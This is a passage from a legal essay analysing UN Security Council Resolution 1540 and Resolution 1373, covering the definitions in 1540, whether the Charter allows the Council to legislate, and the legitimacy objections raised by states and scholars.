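Paragraph 2 requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things. The laws must also cover attempts, complicity, assistance and financing. The prohibition applies "in particular for terrorist purposes", so terrorism is the main concern but not a condition. This avoids the worst problem with Resolution 1373, because a government that denies an armed group is terrorist must still prohibit the group from having a chemical weapon.

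American and British delegates described this as a duty to criminalise, but the paragraph uses "prohibit", where Resolution 1373 used "criminalize". In practice, it's hard to imagine an effective law against private nuclear weapons without a criminal penalty.

**Paragraph 3** is the longest and asks for the most work. States must set up domestic controls to prevent the spread of the weapons and their means of delivery, including controls over "related materials". There are four parts:

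- accounting for these items and securing them during production, use, storage and transport;
- physical protection;
- border controls and policing against illicit trafficking and brokering;
- controls on exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, on the financing and transport connected with them, and on who the end user is, with criminal or civil penalties for violations.

Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that this paragraph requires controls over all such items, whether states or non-state actors hold them. Britain's ambassador said after the vote that the obligations applied equally to the permanent members, and the paragraph's terms are wide enough to include the security of those members' own weapons.

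**Paragraph 4** creates the committee, of all fifteen Council members, to report to the Council on how states implement the resolution. As in Resolution 1373, the Council "decides" to set up the committee but only "calls upon" states to send it a first report, here within six months.

Paragraph 5 bars any interpretation of the resolution's obligations that would "conflict with or alter" the rights and duties of parties to the three weapons treaties. An NPT member, for example, keeps its right to peaceful nuclear technology. The paragraph also protects the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Without this clause, Article 103 of the Charter would make the Council's rules prevail wherever they conflicted with a treaty. The clause covers no other treaties, and Resolution 1373 has no equivalent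 for the convention on terrorist financing.

Akram listed all five paragraphs as legally binding. Datan says only the first three create enforceable duties for states, because only they contain the words "all States shall". Datan's count is more useful for working out what a government has to do, since paragraph 4 mainly organises the Council's own work and paragraph 5 is about how to interpret the rest.

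### The three definitions

Resolution 1373 defined none of its terms, but Resolution 1540 defines three in a footnote, "for the purpose of this resolution only". It doesn't define nuclear, chemical or biological weapons themselves.

A *non-state actor* is any person or organisation, whatever its motive, that lacks "the lawful authority of any State" for the activities the resolution covers. The term includes terrorist cells and ordinary companies that ship chemical weapons without a government's permission.

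The word "lawful" makes the definition hard to apply. Ahlström treats the Khan network as a clear example of a non-state actor working for money. Datan is unsure that the definition would have covered the network, because it was closely tied to the Pakistani state and the lines of authority had been deliberately blurred. If officials secretly approve a sale, the seller can claim state authority, and other governments then have to show that the approval was unlawful. The definition works well against people who act without their government's knowledge, but much less well against people their government is protecting.

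The resolution defines *means of delivery* as "missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems" that can carry the weapons and are "specially designed for such use". Earlier drafts had covered systems *intended* for this use. The narrower wording protects the legitimate trade in rockets and drones, but doesn't settle who decides what a missile was designed for, a question Pakistan raised in the debate. Iran complained that the definition left out fighter aircraft. Ahlström adds that the biological and chemical conventions already ban delivery systems designed for those weapons, so the definition covers few existing systems apart from nuclear missiles.

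*Related materials* are materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery. They must also be covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or appear on national control lists. The footnote doesn't name the treaties or arrangements, and Ahlström notes that it doesn't specify whose national list counts.

Peru and South Africa had asked for a specific list of items to control. The obvious candidates were the lists kept by export-control groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 40 members. But Pakistan, which belonged to neither that group nor its missile equivalent, said such lists could not be imposed on non-members. The sponsors left the point open, and paragraph 6 merely calls on states to draw up their own lists "when necessary". Two governments can therefore apply paragraph 3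 in good faith and still control different goods.

### What "appropriate effective" asks of different states

The phrase "appropriate effective" appears five times in paragraphs 2 and 3 of the resolution. During the open debate, Switzerland complained that the draft's phrase "appropriate and effective laws" was too imprecise, but the final wording is no more precise.

The sponsors presented this vagueness as a concession. France said the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to choose its penalties, regulations and practical measures, and Spain said this leeway kept the resolution from being intrusive. The word "effective" sets a minimum, since a law that nobody enforces is not effective, while "appropriate" lets a state argue about what its circumstances require.

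A country with power reactors, a fuel plant and companies that export precision equipment has to know where its nuclear material is at every stage, guard it, and check who is buying sensitive machinery and why. It needs inspectors, licensing officials and customs officers who can recognise a centrifuge part, but it probably has most of this already. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst say that Britain already had the necessary statutes on biological weapons, chemical weapons, terrorism and exports, so its remaining tasks were to report properly and make sure that its protection and accounting measures were enforced. Such a country can still decide how many guards are enough or how closely to question a regular customer, but others can judge those decisions against its treaty commitments and existing practice.

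A small island state with no nuclear industry still needs the law that paragraph 2 requires, though a short statute might be enough. The first two parts of paragraph 3 may require little of it, perhaps an inventory and a locked store at a veterinary laboratory that keeps dangerous microbes. South Africa warned in the debate that the rules could cover hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics, because so many materials have both peaceful and military uses.

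Even a country with little or no nuclear industry may need controls at its port, because a dealer can send parts through any harbour where officials don't look. The Khan network had used a factory in Malaysia. Singapore, a small state with a very busy port, told the Council that it had brought in a law on strategic goods in January 2003 and had since intercepted several shipments that could have helped to make chemical weapons or missiles. For a quiet harbour with one weekly ferry, a few trained customs officers and a number to call for advice might be enough. A free-trade zone that handles thousands of sealed containers would need a licensing system.

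The text has no scale for deciding where a country falls between these cases. Seven years later the Council asked the committee to consider preparing a technical reference guide, but the guide never appeared, according to *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a study by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. A government with a busy port could pass the short statute, leave the containers unchecked and call its controls appropriate. Other governments could answer that the controls were not effective, but they would have no agreed standard for what a port of that size should do.

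## Does the Charter allow the Council to legislate?

Governments that disagree about which port controls are "appropriate" at least accept that Resolution 1540 binds them, but a government could deny that it has to impose any. Article 25 of the Charter requires states to carry out only those Council decisions made in accordance with the Charter. On the usual view, a resolution beyond the Council's powers (*ultra vires*) creates no duty, even if all fifteen members voted for it.

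Some governments came close to this position in April 2004. Talmon records that Egypt denied the Council had any legislative authority, and that Indonesia thought global legislation was incompatible with the Charter. India objected that the Council was taking on new and wider powers. Resolution 1373 had met much less resistance. When 37 states discussed it in the Council in January 2002, none complained that the Council had legislated.

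The legal argument against the power starts from the premise that the Council has only the powers the Charter gives it. On this argument, the Council can give orders under Chapter VII only after finding a particular threat to the peace, and it may then order only temporary measures to end that threat. The Charter's drafters gave no UN body the power to make general law, and they kept domestic affairs out of the UN's reach. The Council therefore cannot impose general, permanent duties to change criminal codes and export controls. Elberling (2005) takes this side in *The Ultra Vires Character of Legislative Action by the Security Council*, as did Matthew Happold in a 2003 article on Resolution 1373. Nobody disputes the premise, but the other steps are weaker than they look, and most depend on how one reads Article 39.

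### Can a kind of conduct be a threat to the peace?

Happold took Article 39 to mean that the Council can act only on specific situations and conflicts, and so did Elberling in an earlier article with Andreas Zimmermann. The wording of Article 39 gives this reading some support, because it lists threats to the peace alongside breaches of the peace and acts of aggression. An act of aggression such as an invasion happens at a particular place and time, and one might expect the same of a threat.

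In *The Legal Nature of the Security Council*, Wood and Sthoeger agree that breaches of the peace and acts of aggression are likely to be specific, but find nothing in Article 39 that requires threats to be specific too. They also argue that if some threats are general and urgent, and treaties take too long, a reading that leaves the Council unable to respond defeats the Charter's purpose. Talmon points out that Article 1 gives the UN the task of preventing threats as well as removing them. Prevention often means acting against a type of conduct before anyone knows who will engage in it.

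The argument from purpose is not enough by itself, because it could justify almost any power by pointing to a danger that existing powers don't cover. How governments have used the phrase "threat to the peace" is better evidence. In January 1992, twelve years before Resolution 1540, the Council's members, most of them represented by heads of state or government, declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to peace and security. They named no country. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, has used similar language about terrorism, mercenaries and the violent break-up of states. Governments may have agreed to this strong language more readily because the texts imposed no duties. Even so, the texts make it hard to argue that the phrase can only refer to a particular crisis.

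Many governments protested that the Council had made its 2002 and 2003 requests to the International Criminal Court without identifying any threat to the peace. According to Talmon, they did not object to the Council's power to impose general and abstract duties. This also suggests that they regarded the finding of a threat as the real condition for using that power.

Critics worry that the Council's power to legislate would have no clear limit. Talmon can imagine the Council treating organised crime, drug smuggling, large-scale piracy, global epidemics, mass flows of refugees and some kinds of environmental damage as threats to the peace. He requires a reasonable connection between the problem and the use of force. This would exclude many problems, but the Council's own members decide whether the connection exists.

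### Can a "measure" be a law?

Zimmermann and Elberling, among others, think that general duties are too different from the examples in Article 41, such as cutting off trade, to count as measures. An embargo puts pressure on a particular government, and the Council can lift it when that government gives in. A duty to criminalise terrorist financing looks more like a treaty clause, and it has no natural end point.

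The usual reply is that Article 41's list of measures is not exhaustive. Arsanjani's report for the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, compares the article with its predecessor in the Covenant of the League of Nations (*Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes*, 2019). The Covenant required the League's members to impose specified economic and diplomatic sanctions, but only when a state went to war in breach of it. Article 41 does not specify when measures may be imposed or what form they must take.

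A Chapter VII measure does not have to be temporary. After the war over Kuwait, a UN commission marked out the border between Iraq and Kuwait. In 1993 the Council, acting under Chapter VII, declared the commission's decisions final, with no expiry date.

However, the governments that voted for these measures tied them to specific crises. India supported the 1991 resolution on the border on the understanding that the situation had no parallel in the UN's history. The United States described the text as "tailored exclusively to these circumstances" and said it would not support a new role for the Council in fixing boundaries. When the Council created the Yugoslavia tribunal in 1993, Britain, Hungary, Japan, China and Brazil all stressed the exceptional circumstances. The Secretary-General had advised that a treaty was the most appropriate way to set up such a court, but that time was short.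 So although these precedents show that the term "measures" covers many kinds of action, they don't show that it covers general rules.

Talmon argues that if the Council can make states freeze the money of everyone who commits one specific terrorist act, it can make them freeze the money of everyone who commits terrorist acts. This doesn't follow, because a judge may have the power to jail one thief without having the power to pass a law on theft. Talmon's better argument is that abstract threats by their nature call for general measures. If terrorism as such can threaten the peace, an order about one country will miss most of the threat. Wood and Sthoeger also think that the legal question depends on whether a general threat is enough under Chapter VII.

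### What the drafters withheld

The governments that drafted the Charter at San Francisco in 1945 rejected a Philippine proposal to let the General Assembly enact binding rules of international law with the Council's approval. Article 13 instead has the Assembly make recommendations for developing international law. Critics can argue that it would be odd for the drafters to refuse this power to the Assembly, where every member sits, and then give it to the smaller Council without mentioning it.

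The Charter's drafters refused to create a general power to make law, but they did give the Council power to bind all members on matters of peace and security. Talmon calls the Council a legislature confined to that subject. He rejects the argument that it can't make general rules because its role is to act as a policeman, since he thinks its powers depend on the Charter's provisions and not on a description of its general role. Wood and Sthoeger distrust any comparison with national government because the UN has no separation of powers like a state's.

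Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of domestic affairs, adds little to the critics' case because it makes an exception for "enforcement measures" under Chapter VII. In ordinary sanctions, the Council already orders innocent states to change their own rules in order to reach a target elsewhere. If the exception didn't cover an order to Iceland to rewrite its banking law, on the ground that the order enforces nothing against Iceland, which has done nothing wrong, then it wouldn't cover many embargoes either. Legislation differs from sanctions because its target is a kind of conduct, and whether the Council may target conduct again depends on Article 39.

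### Did states accept the practice by complying?

Practice can change how the Charter works, even where its words seem clear, as it did with abstentions by permanent members. According to Arsanjani, the Council adopted 64 substantive decisions between 1946 and 1954 while at least one permanent member abstained. Some elected members questioned this in the early years, but nobody challenged the validity of the decisions. A later UN Secretariat memorandum reported a widely held view that the practice had modified the Charter *de facto*.

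Wood and Sthoeger, who support the legislative power, make a similar claim about Resolutions 1373 and 1540. They note that the Council adopted both unanimously and has repeatedly reaffirmed them, and that nearly all states are doing their best to comply. In their view, no state has seriously suggested that the Council adopted Resolution 1373 unlawfully, and complaints about Resolution 1540 mostly concerned whether the Council should act in this way, not whether it legally could.

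That is persuasive for Resolution 1373. For Resolution 1540, it gives too little weight to what Egypt and Indonesia said, which was plainly about legal power. There is also some doubt about what the supporters thought they were accepting. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, notes that Britain, one of the sponsors, denied in the open debate that the resolution was legislation. A vote for a resolution is weak evidence of support for a legislative power if a sponsor denies that the resolution uses one.

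Compliance does not clearly show that states accept the Council's power to legislate either. A government may pass a law against terrorist financing because it believes the Council had the right to order one, because it wants the law anyway, or because it fears trouble with the United States if it refuses. Only the first motive amounts to accepting the Council's power, and the resulting law looks the same in all three cases.

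Another problem with relying on acceptance is that an act unlawful on the day of the vote may become lawful because nobody resisted it. Hurd observes in *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law* that lawyers interpret the limits on the Council in light of its past actions, so some breaches come to look like informal amendments of the Charter. Each success also makes the next attempt easier. In Marschik's view, states' acceptance of Resolution 1373 helped encourage the Council to legislate again.

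The Council had applied the abstention rule in dozens of decisions over a quarter of a century, with the agreement of all five permanent members, before the International Court of Justice approved it in 1971. The Council has legislated far less often, and that practice has met more objections. The practice probably supports a power to impose general duties against a danger that almost every government already regards as a threat to the peace, but it would be a stretch to say it supports the same power against a danger about which governments disagree.

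### Talmon's limits

Talmon thinks the Council can legislate, but that the Charter restricts what it can enact. Each general duty it imposes must have a genuine link to the maintenance of peace. The Council couldn't decide how far every country's territorial waters extend, though it could find that one country's excessive claim threatens the peace. It could regulate financial transactions connected with terrorism or the spread of weapons, and perhaps those connected with organised crime or drug smuggling, but not financial transactions in general.

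Article 26 sets another limit. It makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments and submitting them to UN members. Since the members are free to reject the plans, Talmon concludes that the Council can't impose general disarmament. It can't ban all states from developing or possessing a type of weapon, cap their military budgets, or make them report their arms sales to the UN's register. It can still disarm a particular state whose past conduct makes its weapons a threat, as it did with Iraq in 1991.

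Other lawyers, including Paul Szasz, read Article 26 differently. In 1993 Szasz and William Epstein argued that the Council could stop parties from using their right to withdraw from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. On Talmon's reading it could not, because it would be imposing an arms-control rule by order. Resolution 1540 is easier to defend than such an order because its main prohibitions concern weapons in private hands.

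Talmon also derives a test of necessity and proportionality from several Charter articles on enforcement and self-defence. He argues that Council legislation is always emergency legislation, so it is justified only if treaties and custom would be inadequate. Switzerland took the same position in the 2004 debate, and several other governments also stressed urgency. The test doesn't require a complete gap in the law. Talmon considers Resolution 1373 justified because only four states had ratified the financing convention by September 2001. He doesn't think rules made in an emergency have to be temporary.

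Talmon admits that proportionality restrains the Council very little in practice. The Charter leaves the Council to assess its own measures, so a resolution would fail the test only if its effect on states were manifestly out of proportion to its aim.

Several governments proposed a different limit, that the Council may not alter treaties states have freely joined. Talmon rejects this in its broad form because, under Article 103, a valid Council decision prevails over a conflicting treaty and may change the treaty's effect without changing its text. He accepts that the Council should not impose whole treaties on states that haven't joined them, because treaties contain technical and administrative clauses that aren't needed to maintain peace. Resolution 1373 stayed within this limit. It made selected duties from the terrorist financing convention binding on all states, but only urged them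 to join the convention itself.

Talmon's last condition is procedural. Article 31 lets a UN member without a Council seat take part in a discussion, without a vote, when the Council considers that its interests are specially affected. Talmon argues that legislation so obviously affects every state's vital interests that the Council loses this discretion and must hear any member that wants to speak. The open meeting on Resolution 1540 satisfied this condition, but the five-minute meeting on Resolution 1373 gave nobody outside the Council a chance to speak.

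These limits are sensible, and a government could use them to argue against a draft it dislikes. But a government that loses the vote has nowhere to appeal.

### Who could decide?

The Charter's drafters deliberately gave no single body the final say over its meaning. At San Francisco, a committee on legal problems concluded that each UN body would inevitably interpret the parts of the Charter that concern its own work. An interpretation that was not "generally acceptable" would have no binding force, but the committee did not explain how anyone would establish this. The lawyer Louis Sohn, whom Arsanjani quotes, later stated the converse, that a generally acceptable interpretation is binding. Neither version requires unanimity, so Egypt's objection alone could not defeat the Council's reading.

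Belgium proposed that a state in a dispute before the Council could ask the world court whether a decision infringed its essential rights. If the court thought so, the Council would have to reconsider the matter or pass it to the General Assembly. The Soviet Union objected that the Council might become a defendant, and Britain objected that judges would end up deciding political questions. The United States and France also opposed the proposal, and Belgium withdrew it. The proposal concerned the Council's role in settling disputes peacefully, so it might not have applied to Chapter VII orders anyway.

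The Assembly or the Council can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on whether the Council may legislate, but neither has done so. Courts have only touched on this question in cases about other issues.

Some UN members refused to pay for peacekeeping in Suez and the Congo, so the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether members had to share the cost. In *Certain Expenses* (1962), the Court advised that these were expenses of the UN. It said that each UN body must, at least initially, determine its own jurisdiction, and that action appropriate to one of the UN's purposes is presumed not to be *ultra vires* (beyond the UN's powers). This presumption helps defenders of Resolution 1373 because it puts the burden on critics. But it can be rebutted, and the Court was considering who pays for peacekeepers, not a general order to change national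 law.

The Court came closer in the *Lockerbie* case. In 1992 it found that Resolution 748 prevailed over the Montreal Convention, but only "prima facie". The judges were deciding on interim measures and left the resolution's final legal effect open. In 1998 they allowed the case to proceed despite American and British objections, but the parties dropped it in 2003, before any judgment on the merits. A judgment would in any case have concerned orders aimed at a single country. As Talmon points out, a Council order can prevail over a treaty only if the Council had the power to give the order.

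The fullest judicial discussion is in the *Tadić* decision of 1995. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes, argued that the Council had no power to create the Yugoslavia tribunal that was trying him. The tribunal's appeals chamber held that it could consider this argument because a court must be able to check its own jurisdiction. It said that the Council is not above the law and that its discretion to find a threat to the peace is wide but not unlimited. It found the tribunal lawful because the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, and the article's one condition is that measures don't involve force.

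Both sides can cite *Tadić*. Its broad reading of Article 41 favours the Council, but the case arose from an actual war, and the judges wrote in the same decision that the UN has no legislature. The decision also didn't bind other courts. Two years later, trial judges at the Council's tribunal for Rwanda held that assessments such as whether a threat to the peace exists were not open to judicial review.

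The *Kadi* litigation is the best-known successful challenge to rules that came from the Council. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was on the sanctions list that grew out of Resolution 1267, and an EU regulation froze his assets. In 2005 the EU's Court of First Instance held that it could test the underlying resolutions only against *jus cogens* norms. It said a resolution that broke those norms would bind nobody, but it found no breach. In 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had violated his rights to a defence, to effective judicial review and to property.

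The higher court reviewed only the EU's regulation, so the resolutions remained binding in international law. Kadi's complaint was that he had been listed without a fair hearing, which is a separate issue from whether the Council can make general rules. Powell, in *The United Nations Security Council, terrorism and the rule of law*, likewise separates the listing system from the Council's "legislation". A court could review a national law that implements Resolution 1373 in the same way, but it would be deciding whether that law respects rights and would not have to rule on the Council's powers.

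A government that thinks a legislative resolution exceeds the Council's powers can refuse to comply and see how others react. The Institute for International Law and Justice (2017) at New York University describes the Council as a creature of law whose authority is ultimately subject only to political sanctions, such as a challenge in the General Assembly or a refusal to obey. Even Wood and Sthoeger, who think the Council has the power to legislate, warn that states may stop complying if it routinely acts as a world legislator.

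### Binding without a power to legislate

Wang argues that neither a broad reading of Chapter VII nor the idea of the Council as the legislature of a world government can justify a general power to make law. Wang also argues that the resolutions are not in themselves one of the sources of law that the International Court of Justice must apply under Article 38 of its Statute. But in Wang's view they still bind states, as acts of *détournement de pouvoir* (the use of a power for a purpose other than the one it was granted for), and are not *ultra vires*.

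The phrase comes from French administrative law and means the misuse of a power. If an official has no power to make a decision, nobody has to obey it. If the official has the power but uses it for the wrong purpose, the decision normally stands until a court annuls it. No court can annul a Council resolution, so on this approach Resolutions 1373 and 1540 would stay in force.

This fits the behaviour of many states, which complied with both resolutions without conceding that the Council could make law whenever it liked. It also avoids an awkward result of the *ultra vires* view, which implies that governments passed laws to meet duties that never existed.

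The charge that the Council misused its powers fits the facts less well, because misuse normally requires an improper purpose, such as closing a shop on health grounds to help a competitor. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 to suppress terrorism and Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, and both aims fall within its responsibility for peace. The critics object instead to the general and permanent form of the rules. Talmon also has a simpler answer on Article 38, which is that the article includes treaties, the Charter is a treaty, and binding resolutions are secondary law made under it.

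States must obey the two existing resolutions whether Wang or Talmon is right, but the disagreement would matter if someone proposed a third. If Talmon is right, its sponsors could cite the first two as proper uses of an existing power and argue about whether the new one was necessary and linked to peace. If Wang is right, they would be asking the Council to misuse its powers again, and an opponent could say so without rejecting the laws the Council had already passed against terrorist financing and private weapons.

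## Why states and scholars called the resolutions illegitimate, and the replies

A government can believe that the Council acted within its powers and still think the result unfair. *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy* treats legitimacy as a socially recognised entitlement to power, and points out that a properly adopted law can authorise atrocities. Legality alone therefore does not give those bound by a rule good reason to accept it. Conversely, Velásquez-Ruiz (2011), in *In the Name of International Peace and Security*, argues that the Council exceeded its powers with Resolutions 1373 and 1540, but finds that states generally accepted both.

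Acceptance matters because the Council has no customs officers or prosecutors of its own. Simon Chesterman of New York University, who wrote up a panel discussion among lawyers in November 2004, noted that the Council depends on member states to carry out its legislation. He concluded that the legitimacy of such decisions would increasingly depend on whether those states had taken part in making them. A government that resents a rule can pass a short statute and never enforce it, without openly defying the rule.

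### Fifteen governments decide for the rest

The day before the vote on Resolution 1540, India's ambassador, Nambiar (2004), complained in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* that the Council was increasingly assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers on behalf of the international community". He did not object to the resolution's aim. India had steered two resolutions through the General Assembly on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and Nambiar said that it generally supported the Council's draft.

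Pakistan voted for the resolution as a member of the Council. But in explaining the vote, Akram (2004) said in *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" and that a body of fifteen states is not representative.

Others had made similar complaints on the afternoon of the open debate, as the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004) records. Nepal accused the Council of trying to create something like a treaty "by its fiat", and warned it against becoming "a world legislature, a world administration and a world court rolled into one". Speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, Malaysia pointed out that governments, parliaments and private companies everywhere would have to act on the text, and asked the Council not to rush.

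One reply is that the Council is representative because the General Assembly elects ten of its fifteen members, with seats spread across the world's regions. Velásquez-Ruiz doubts this, because the sharpest disagreements are sometimes between neighbours. In 2004 Pakistan held an elected seat and India did not, and nobody would have regarded Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, as speaking for India.

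The sponsors relied more on urgency. Britain's delegate argued that only the Council could act "with the necessary speed and authority". He did not want to delay the resolution for treaty talks whose length, scope and success were uncertain. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said that "time is not on our side".

Chile offered some support for this in its speech, complaining that some governments had used the consensus rule to obstruct a protocol for checking compliance with the biological weapons convention. But Pakistan cited the same protocol against the sponsors, recalling that governments had negotiated it for eight years before it was summarily rejected. The United States, which was among the states now arguing that treaties were too slow, had helped to stop the protocol by rejecting it in 2001.

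Indonesia pointed out another weakness in the argument from urgency: the five permanent members had taken several months to settle the draft among themselves, and everyone else needed adequate time too. Urgency is a good reason to prefer the Council to a ten-year treaty conference, but since the five had taken half a year, it was a poor reason to give other governments only a few weeks.

#### States that stay outside treaties

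New Zealand supported the resolution partly because it would restrain states that had "deliberately chosen to stand outside" the main weapons treaties. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so the country whose behaviour matters most can refuse to join. This is a serious problem when one country's weak controls endanger all the others, because a smuggler needs only one factory or port.

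However, calling a state a holdout assumes that the treaty it refused was fair, when the government may have refused because it was a bad bargain. India told the Council that treaties should rest on a "balance of obligations", and that universal adherence was the true test of their legitimacy. India had stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. The holdout argument is therefore strongest for duties that nearly everyone already thinks reasonable, such as not giving a nerve agent to a private group, and weaker for duties that benefit some states at the expense of others.

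#### Consent to an exception

Several governments accepted the Council's action only as an exception. Algeria said the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but that the Council should still respond to so serious a threat because no binding rules existed. The Philippines called the text an exceptional measure that departed from "time-tested modes of creating multilateral obligations". South Korea wanted the Council to use its legislative authority "with caution, and in exceptional circumstances". Mexico worried about the precedent for other new issues on the world agenda.

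Many of them also expected a treaty to follow. The Non-Aligned Movement hoped the resolution would form the basis for one, and Akram hoped new treaties would relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities". No general treaty on private groups' access to these weapons has replaced the resolution, so the exceptional measure remains in place.

Most states passed laws under both resolutions, and many co-sponsored later texts. Defenders can cite this record, because it is hard to call a rule illegitimate when the governments under it keep endorsing it. But Nambiar had already told the open debate that the Council's unanimity on Resolution 1373 had not ensured good implementation. In his view, the reports required under that resolution and the Taliban sanctions had produced repetitive paperwork without matching results. States may comply in this way only because sending in a report is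 easier than arguing.

### Rules that cannot be enforced against the veto holders

The five permanent members are the only states that the nuclear treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. The treaty obliges them to work towards disarmament, and in 2000 they promised to eliminate their arsenals, a promise that South Africa called an "unequivocal undertaking" in the open debate. Akram argued that the Council can't enforce these obligations because any of the five can veto the attempt. He concluded that it should not take charge of non-proliferation and disarmament for the whole world.

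Britain replied that Resolution 1540 binds the permanent members like every other state. That is correct, but permanent members can veto sanctions against themselves. If a French laboratory lost track of dangerous material, France would be in breach just as Peru would be in the same situation, but France could block the sanctions and Peru could not.

The choice of subject may matter even more. Resolution 1540 deals with weapons that private groups might acquire, and its operative paragraphs place no new disarmament duty on the states that already have thousands of them. According to the UN Security Council's record of the morning session, Cuba complained of a "double standard" because the text's main author had the world's largest military budget and was developing new nuclear weapons. Many friendlier governments, including New Zealand, Norway and Jordan, also argued that eliminating the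 weapons was the best or only guarantee that terrorists would never get them.

Spain answered that the resolution wouldn't make any nuclear power disarm faster, and that adding paragraphs on disarmament would dilute its purpose. Britain feared that too many extra issues would lead to deadlock. This is sensible drafting advice, because a narrow text is easier to pass and to carry out. But in effect, Spain and Britain also conceded the critics' point that the Council can make law for everyone on private access to nuclear weapons, where its five permanent members agree, but not on those members' own weapons.

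José Alvarez's 2003 article "Hegemonic International Law Revisited" takes its title from scholars' term for rules that a dominant state shapes to suit its own interests. Alvarez objected that Council legislation "circumvents the vehicle par excellence of community interest", meaning the multilateral treaty, as quoted in *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter* (2011). At a treaty conference, a powerful state usually has to offer something to get others to sign, while in the Council it needs eight other votes and no veto.

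The word "hegemonic" fits Resolution 1373 better than Resolution 1540. The United States drafted Resolution 1373 and got it adopted within days in 2001. For Resolution 1540 in 2004, it needed the support of China, which made it drop the clause on intercepting shipments. That looks more like rule by the five permanent members than by one power. The difference is small for other states, though they do benefit when the five disagree, because each can block provisions that would help only one of the others.

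Nambiar also asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Under the draft, the Council would write the rules and its own members would judge how well other states followed them. He proposed opening the new committee to states outside the Council that had relevant expertise, and Japan wanted it to recruit staff from non-members. Neither idea would have affected the veto, but under both, some people from outside the Council would have been present when the committee discussed a permanent member's report. The Council restricted the committee's membership to Council members.

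### How much debate is enough?

Johnstone (2008), in *Legislation and adjudication in the UN security council*, calls the Council's weakness a "deliberative deficit". He draws on the theory of deliberative democracy, which holds that a decision gains authority when those affected have exchanged reasons about it and could influence the outcome. On this view, even an unrepresentative body can improve its standing by debating openly and answering objections. Johnstone also argues that better deliberation would make the Council's legislative decisions more effective, because carrying them out requires broad international support.

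The Council's ordinary way of working is badly suited to making law. Egypt told the open debate that the "temporary and immediate nature" of the Council's work made it hard to develop careful, lasting arrangements. Chesterman made the same point by comparing the Council to a police officer, whose useful speed on the street would be a fault in a legislature. Velásquez-Ruiz adds that the Council is staffed by diplomats seeking political advantage for their governments, whereas good legislation needs experts who will look for side effects.

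In the open debate of 2004, governments did point out some side effects. South Africa worried about hospitals and veterinary clinics, and the Non-Aligned Movement warned that vague definitions would leave national officials with "time-consuming and painstaking interpretation". Neither problem would have been obvious to five governments bargaining over interdiction at sea. The Council didn't solve either, but officials and judges could at least see that governments had foreseen them.

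The sponsors called their consultations unprecedented. They had briefed regional groups and met the Non-Aligned Movement on 6 April, more than two weeks before the debate. Malaysia thanked them for it, and Austria praised a "transparent and inclusive process". Nepal, on the same afternoon, called the Council's decision-making "opaque and exclusive". These descriptions can be reconciled, because the sponsors explained their text and listened to comments but decided in private which to accept, and they didn't have to give reasons for rejecting the rest.

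In the debate on 22 April, Lauro Baja of the Philippines told the Council that if the wider membership could "own" the effort, "the law on the books will be the law on the ground". After the vote, according to the UN Security Council's record, he said that the danger should override "any legal niceties" about the resolution's implications. By then his government had become a sponsor. Supporters would say that the consultations had won over a doubtful government, while a sceptic would say that the Philippines had gained a place among the resolution's authors, which most of the states at the debate could never have.

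This is the easiest complaint about the two resolutions for the Council to address. The Council went from hearing no speeches in 2001 to hearing a full day of them in 2004, without a change to the Charter. It could go further by publishing drafts earlier or requiring sponsors to reply in writing to the main objections.

### What is left for parliaments

A treaty normally goes to a national parliament before it binds the country, and the parliament can refuse it, delay it or demand reservations. A legislative resolution creates the international duty on the day of the vote, and parliament's task is then to carry it out. Brazil's request to protect the independence of national legislatures reflected this concern, and Pakistan objected to obligations that "sovereign legislatures have not freely accepted".

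India made the strongest objection. Nambiar wrote that his country would not accept "externally prescribed norms or standards, whatever their source" on matters within its Parliament's jurisdiction, if they conflicted with its constitution, its national interests or its sovereignty. Read literally, this would let India decide which Council decisions to obey, which Article 25 of the Charter does not allow. It makes better sense as a political warning that India's elected legislators would not pass a law merely because fifteen ambassadors on the Council had voted for it.

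This objection applies even to states that vote for the resolution, because it concerns the balance of power between a government and its parliament. Ministers instruct the ambassador, so they can help create an international duty and then tell legislators they have no choice. Britain's delegate presented something close to this as an advantage when he said Chapter VII would give states "the increased authority they need to introduce robust domestic measures". The American vote in September 2001 likewise committed the United States to rules on terrorist financing nine months before it joined the relevant convention.

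The usual reply, which France and Spain gave in the open debate, is that states still choose how to carry out the resolutions. Kazakhstan, which supported the text, also thought each state should decide for itself which steps to take.

This answers much of the objection to Resolution 1540. A parliament can decide which agency issues export licences, what counts as an offence and how long the sentences should be, but it can't decide to have no controls. The reply is weaker for Resolution 1373, which required parliaments to create particular crimes and treat them as serious. That resolution did leave the definition of terrorism open, and some governments used this freedom in ways that harmed human rights. Letting a country choose the means therefore protects its independence, but whether this also protects its citizens depends on who makes the choice.

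Publishing a legislative draft several months before the Council votes would help a little, because parliaments could debate it and press their governments for changes. Parliaments in the fifteen states on the Council might even influence the vote, but those in other states could influence only what their governments said to the Council.

### Does the problem need a world rule?

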